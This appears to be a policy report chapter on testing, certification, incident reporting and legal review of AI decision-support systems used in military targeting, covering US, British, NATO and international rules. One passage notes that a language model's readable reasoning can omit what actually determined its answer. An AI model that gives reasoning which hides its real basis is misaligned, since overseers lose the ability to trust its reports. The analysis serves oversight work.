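Probasco and colleagues want operators to qualify through classroom study and practical experience, with a demanding exam for anyone whose system supports lethal decisions. They name the training programme of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, as an early model. The idea is sound, but the exam has to test whether people catch errors, and a short exam does this badly. If examiners plant ten errors and require candidates to catch eight, someone who catches 70% of errors in the long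 run would still pass 38% of the time. With 40 planted errors and a pass mark of 32, that person would pass 11% of the time, and someone who catches 90% of errors would pass 98% of the time. The qualification should also expire when an update changes the kinds of errors the software makes.

Certification covers the whole unit, and CSET wants it to be frequent or even continuous because conditions keep changing. A single unit could never run 3,000 clean trials, but it can detect a large drop in performance. For example, if a recogniser's flags are normally 90% correct, staff could check 50 of them each week against other evidence and raise an alarm if ten or more are wrong. If precision fell to 80%, this rule would have a 56% chance of catching the fall in the first week and an 80% chance within two. It would produce a false alarm about once in 40 weeks. Checking flags measures only precision,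 so staff would need a separate sample to measure recall.

Who certifies the unit matters too. CSET suggests sharing performance data with data scientists and test experts, but it leaves certification to leaders, who may be under pressure to keep the system running. The officer responsible for AI risks could face the same pressure if the commander writes the officer's performance review. An outside team that chooses the test cases would make the certificate more credible.

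The case for incident records is the strongest, because they cost little and every other measure depends on them. The 2025 report calls for a central collection that operators and researchers can search, and for officers to file reports much as safety officers report accidents. It also recommends publishing some of the reports so that other armed forces can avoid the same errors and a rival state is less likely to mistake a software failure for an attack. When the report appeared in April 2025, the Pentagon was still working out how to document such incidents.

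The analyst's 2019 note about the Minab site did not reach the people who needed it. A collection of incident records could fail in the same way unless the platform shows a warning when someone opens the affected tool or database entry.

Incident counts also need to be reported with the number of recommendations the system made, since ten errors in 100 recommendations is a much higher rate than ten in 100,000. Even rates can mislead. If one unit reports 30 errors and another reports three from the same number of recommendations, the first may have worse software or staff who look harder for errors. Planting the same known errors in both units' exercises would show which explanation is right.

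## Official rules on testing, responsibility and lawful use

CSET's checklist is voluntary. Directive 3000.09, the best-known US policy on military autonomy, is binding within the Pentagon, but it covers weapons, not software that only gives advice. The rules that apply to an AI-DSS come from a 2025 statute, general principles for military AI and the law of armed conflict.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires of weapons

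The Department of Defense's January 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve every shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a congressional analyst's reading that someone can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

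Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. For the second approval, the officials check that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. They also check that trained operators can understand and deactivate it, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or environment requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, but a December 2025 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days.

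The directive requires officials to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but sets no maximum failure rate. A senior research official oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets an operator has selected, do not need the senior review, but they still need testing, trained operators and a legal review.

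### Why advice falls outside the directive

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". An AI-DSS usually falls under this exclusion because it recommends targets but does not fire on them.

The same function can therefore fall inside or outside the directive depending on where the software runs. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes identifying possible targets, pointing them out to operators and ranking those already selected. The directive applies when a tank's own software does this for its gunner, but probably does not apply to Maven when it does the same on a screen in a headquarters. The directive may not cover the artillery that fires either, because it also excludes unguided munitions.

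The directive is also poorly suited to errors in advice. It defines an unintended engagement mainly as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. If a database wrongly lists a building as a barracks, a missile fired at it still hits the target the commander intended. The definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, so a lawyer could argue that such a strike counts, but most of the safeguards concern weapons that behave unexpectedly.

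The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) dated the latest version to January 2023, and in late July Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The January 2023 text is the latest version that can be confirmed.

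CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should treat targeting software as a weapon in its own right. Its proposed definition covers any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would cover a future Maven that ordered strikes on its own, but not one that needed an officer's approval, so the gap for decision aids would remain. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose adding oversight rules for AI-DSS to the directive, which would close that gap.

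### US testing rules that do reach decision aids

The Pentagon's five ethical principles of 2020 apply to all its AI. They require each system to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout its life, but they set no standard for passing the tests. The Pentagon's 2025 testing guidebook has more practical detail, including how to test operators and software together, but it is advice for the people who run test programmes and sets no deadlines.

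The most important legal requirement is section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026. The NDAA is the annual law that sets US defence policy. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) sets four deadlines:

| Deadline | What has to happen | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up a team to develop a standard assessment framework | Defense secretary; the Pentagon's AI chief leads the team |
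| 1 January 2027 | Choose organisations to lead on AI in each functional area | Defense secretary |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework, including performance standards and test procedures | The team |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess every major AI system | Defense secretary |

The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step. If it finishes the framework on its due date, it will have seven months to assess every major system.

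A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or other Pentagon work, and affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven, with more than 100,000 users, almost certainly qualifies. A personnel system with 500 users might also qualify, but a specialised targeting tool with 40 would not. Basumallik and colleagues similarly object that some of the most powerful systems may be available to very few people.

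Section 1533 also does not specify what happens to a system that does badly, so the Pentagon could complete its assessment of Maven, find serious faults and keep using it unchanged. The required contents of the framework mostly concern AI models. The team may add other elements, and it must match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. But unless the team includes live databases and the people using them in the assessment, a system could pass with the kind of fault that contributed to the Minab strike.

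U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the defense secretary 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop a cybersecurity policy for AI. According to Lawfare, section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI. NSPM-11 set a deadline of 3 October 2026 for the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard testing methods for White House review. The methods are to be published after that review, but only "where appropriate".

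### A strategy built on speed, and fewer testers

By contrast, the Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 prioritises speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote Defense Secretary Hegseth's statement in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy's best-known deadline calls for the newest commercial models to be available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. The strategy also sets up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute, which means the board could set aside much of the Pentagon's own testing policy, but not section 1533.

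Detecting a small drop in a system's success rate takes roughly 1,500 trials, so finishing within thirty days would mean running 50 a day from the day of release. That is feasible for tasks that software can score automatically, such as recognising vehicles in stored images, but not for exercises with a real staff.

Fewer people are also available to do independent testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that took the Pentagon's operational testing office from 94 staff to 46. The 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The same article describes a Senate committee's draft that would make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons and military AI work in realistic conditions. With 46 people, the office would have to choose a few systems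 to examine closely or rely on tests run by developers and the services.

### British and NATO rules

The main British policy is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers the ministry's AI in general, so it applies to a program that ranks targets even if the program is not part of a weapon. Defence organisations must name a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical as well as safety risks, and the riskiest projects need approval at a higher level.

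The British policy avoids the main gap in Directive 3000.09, because nobody has to decide whether the software is a weapon before the policy applies. It also has a named officer for AI, which US critics are still asking for, although that officer answers for an organisation's use of AI and not for each strike. The policy's weakness is that the ministry largely checks its own work, whereas in the US, section 1533 at least requires briefings to Congress by fixed dates.

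NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including lawfulness, traceability and reliability. A revised strategy in 2024 called for shared arrangements for testing AI across the alliance. Both apply to decision aids, including the version of Maven that NATO bought in 2025. But member states keep their own laws and approval procedures, so two allied officers who receive the same recommendation could have to follow different rules before acting on it.

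### What the law of armed conflict requires

The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, regardless of the software used to plan it. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions states the relevant duties most fully. Britain has ratified the protocol, and the United States accepts the basic duties as binding although it has not ratified it.

*Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objectives. In case of doubt, the protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian and that a school or house is not in military use. The law sets no percentage for how much doubt rules out an attack, so a confidence score does not settle the question. But if a commander knows that only 15% of a recogniser's flags are correct, a flag alone could hardly justify attacking the vehicle beside the wood.

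*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building and how far a blast will reach, but there is no agreed unit for comparing five civilian deaths with the destruction of a command post. Any program that labels an attack "proportionate" therefore contains somebody's judgement about how to weigh them.

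*Precautions in attack* require planners to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. What counts as feasible depends on the time and information available, so better software may raise the standard. If a platform can compare 1,000 database entries with recent satellite images in an hour, a staff with an hour to spare will find it harder to justify skipping the comparison.

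### Whether a decision aid needs a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This clearly covers a new missile, but lawyers disagree about whether it also covers software that recommends where to send one.

The case against reviewing an AI-DSS as a weapon is that advice does not injure anyone. Armies also use maps, radios and weather forecasts to plan attacks, and do not usually review them as weapons. The same AI-DSS can support lawful and unlawful strikes, so its legality depends on each decision. A review before purchase would also go out of date when the vendor replaced the language model or the staff found a new use for the platform.

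The argument for legally reviewing an AI-DSS starts from the words "means or method" in the duty to conduct reviews, which would add little if they covered only weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2006 guide to legal reviews, reads the duty broadly and stresses that reviewers cannot assess a weapon in isolation from the way a force will use it. If a force chooses most of its targets with an AI-DSS, the software is part of how it fights. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want legal reviews of these systems to be mandatory.

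Drawing on a 2025 article by the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, Kahn and colleagues attribute over-reliance mainly to human error, unless standard procedures require operators to carry out recommendations without critical thought. This supports the sceptics, since the software alone may not break any rule. But it also supports the other side, because procedures are written in advance, apply to many attacks and determine how a force fights, so they look much more like a method of warfare than a map does.

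A workable compromise would be to require a legal review of an AI-DSS, together with its procedures, when its output substantially shapes who or what a force attacks. This would cover a target-ranking system but not a tool that plans ammunition deliveries. Lawyers could attach conditions, such as a recent image for every building, and would have to repeat the review when the system or its use changed substantially, as the directive already requires for autonomous weapons.

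### International statements on automation bias

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It is not legally binding, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

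UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons have produced similar language. A provisional text from May 2025 included measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This goes further than the declaration in one respect, because detecting bias requires some kind of measurement, such as planting errors in an exercise. But the talks concern weapons, and Nadibaidze and colleagues criticise the international debate for concentrating on the use of weapons, the last stage of targeting, while AI already influences the earlier stages. They suggest binding rules, shared standards built up from practice, or both.

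Neither text explains how to show that a state has complied. A government could meet the declaration's provision on paper with a one-hour course, even if its operators still accepted most of the wrong recommendations they saw.

### Accountability and the case for speed

The official case for adopting AI quickly is based on safety as well as military advantage. The White House argues that AI can protect troops and make operations more precise, that earlier bureaucracy slowed adoption, and that rivals are using the technology with little regard for human oversight. CSIS adds that caution carries its own risk, because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine and the US cannot match that by deliberating. If targeting software prevents mistaken strikes, each month of delay also means more deaths, though nobody has yet shown that the software has this effect.

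Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposals differ greatly in how much they would slow a force down.

NSPM-11 already holds commanders responsible in general terms. Naming a person accountable for each engagement would take almost no extra effort and would make it harder for the analyst, the commander and the vendor to blame each other. But it would not give that person time to think. An officer accountable for 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each.

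Careful human review of every AI-generated target at every stage would require more staff. If there were 1,000 targets a day, four stages and five minutes for each review, it would take 14 reviewers on duty around the clock, or about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. That is about twice the size of the XVIII Airborne Corps's 20-person cell, and five minutes would still be too short for difficult cases.

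Keeping logs would cause little delay, since the platform can record them automatically. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want to preserve the models' readable reasoning. This reasoning is worth keeping, but it can omit what determined an answer, as the experiments with English and Japanese prompts showed. Investigators would learn more from a log that also recorded the model version and the age of the data.

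*Purchasing standards* do conflict with speed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that contracts could require AI systems to produce faithful reasoning and require vendors to declare what they cannot explain. Nobody can yet guarantee that a language model's reasoning is faithful, so a strict version of this rule might exclude every leading model. Vendors could more easily meet a requirement to disclose known limits and submit to independent tests. NSPM-11 is a useful starting point because it directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This control is meant to keep vendors from interfering with military operations, but it would also let testers check a new version before it reaches a headquarters.

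Congress is considering some of these ideas for the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The House version would require the Pentagon to update its policy within a year and include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends the use of force with AI-enabled systems. The House Armed Services Committee has also proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The Senate committee's draft would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. The House passed its bill by 216 to 212 in July, but the Senate had not taken up its version on the floor by 18 September, according to *POGO's FY27 NDAA Recommendations, Revisited* (Burger, 2026). Negotiators from the two chambers still had to agree on a final text.
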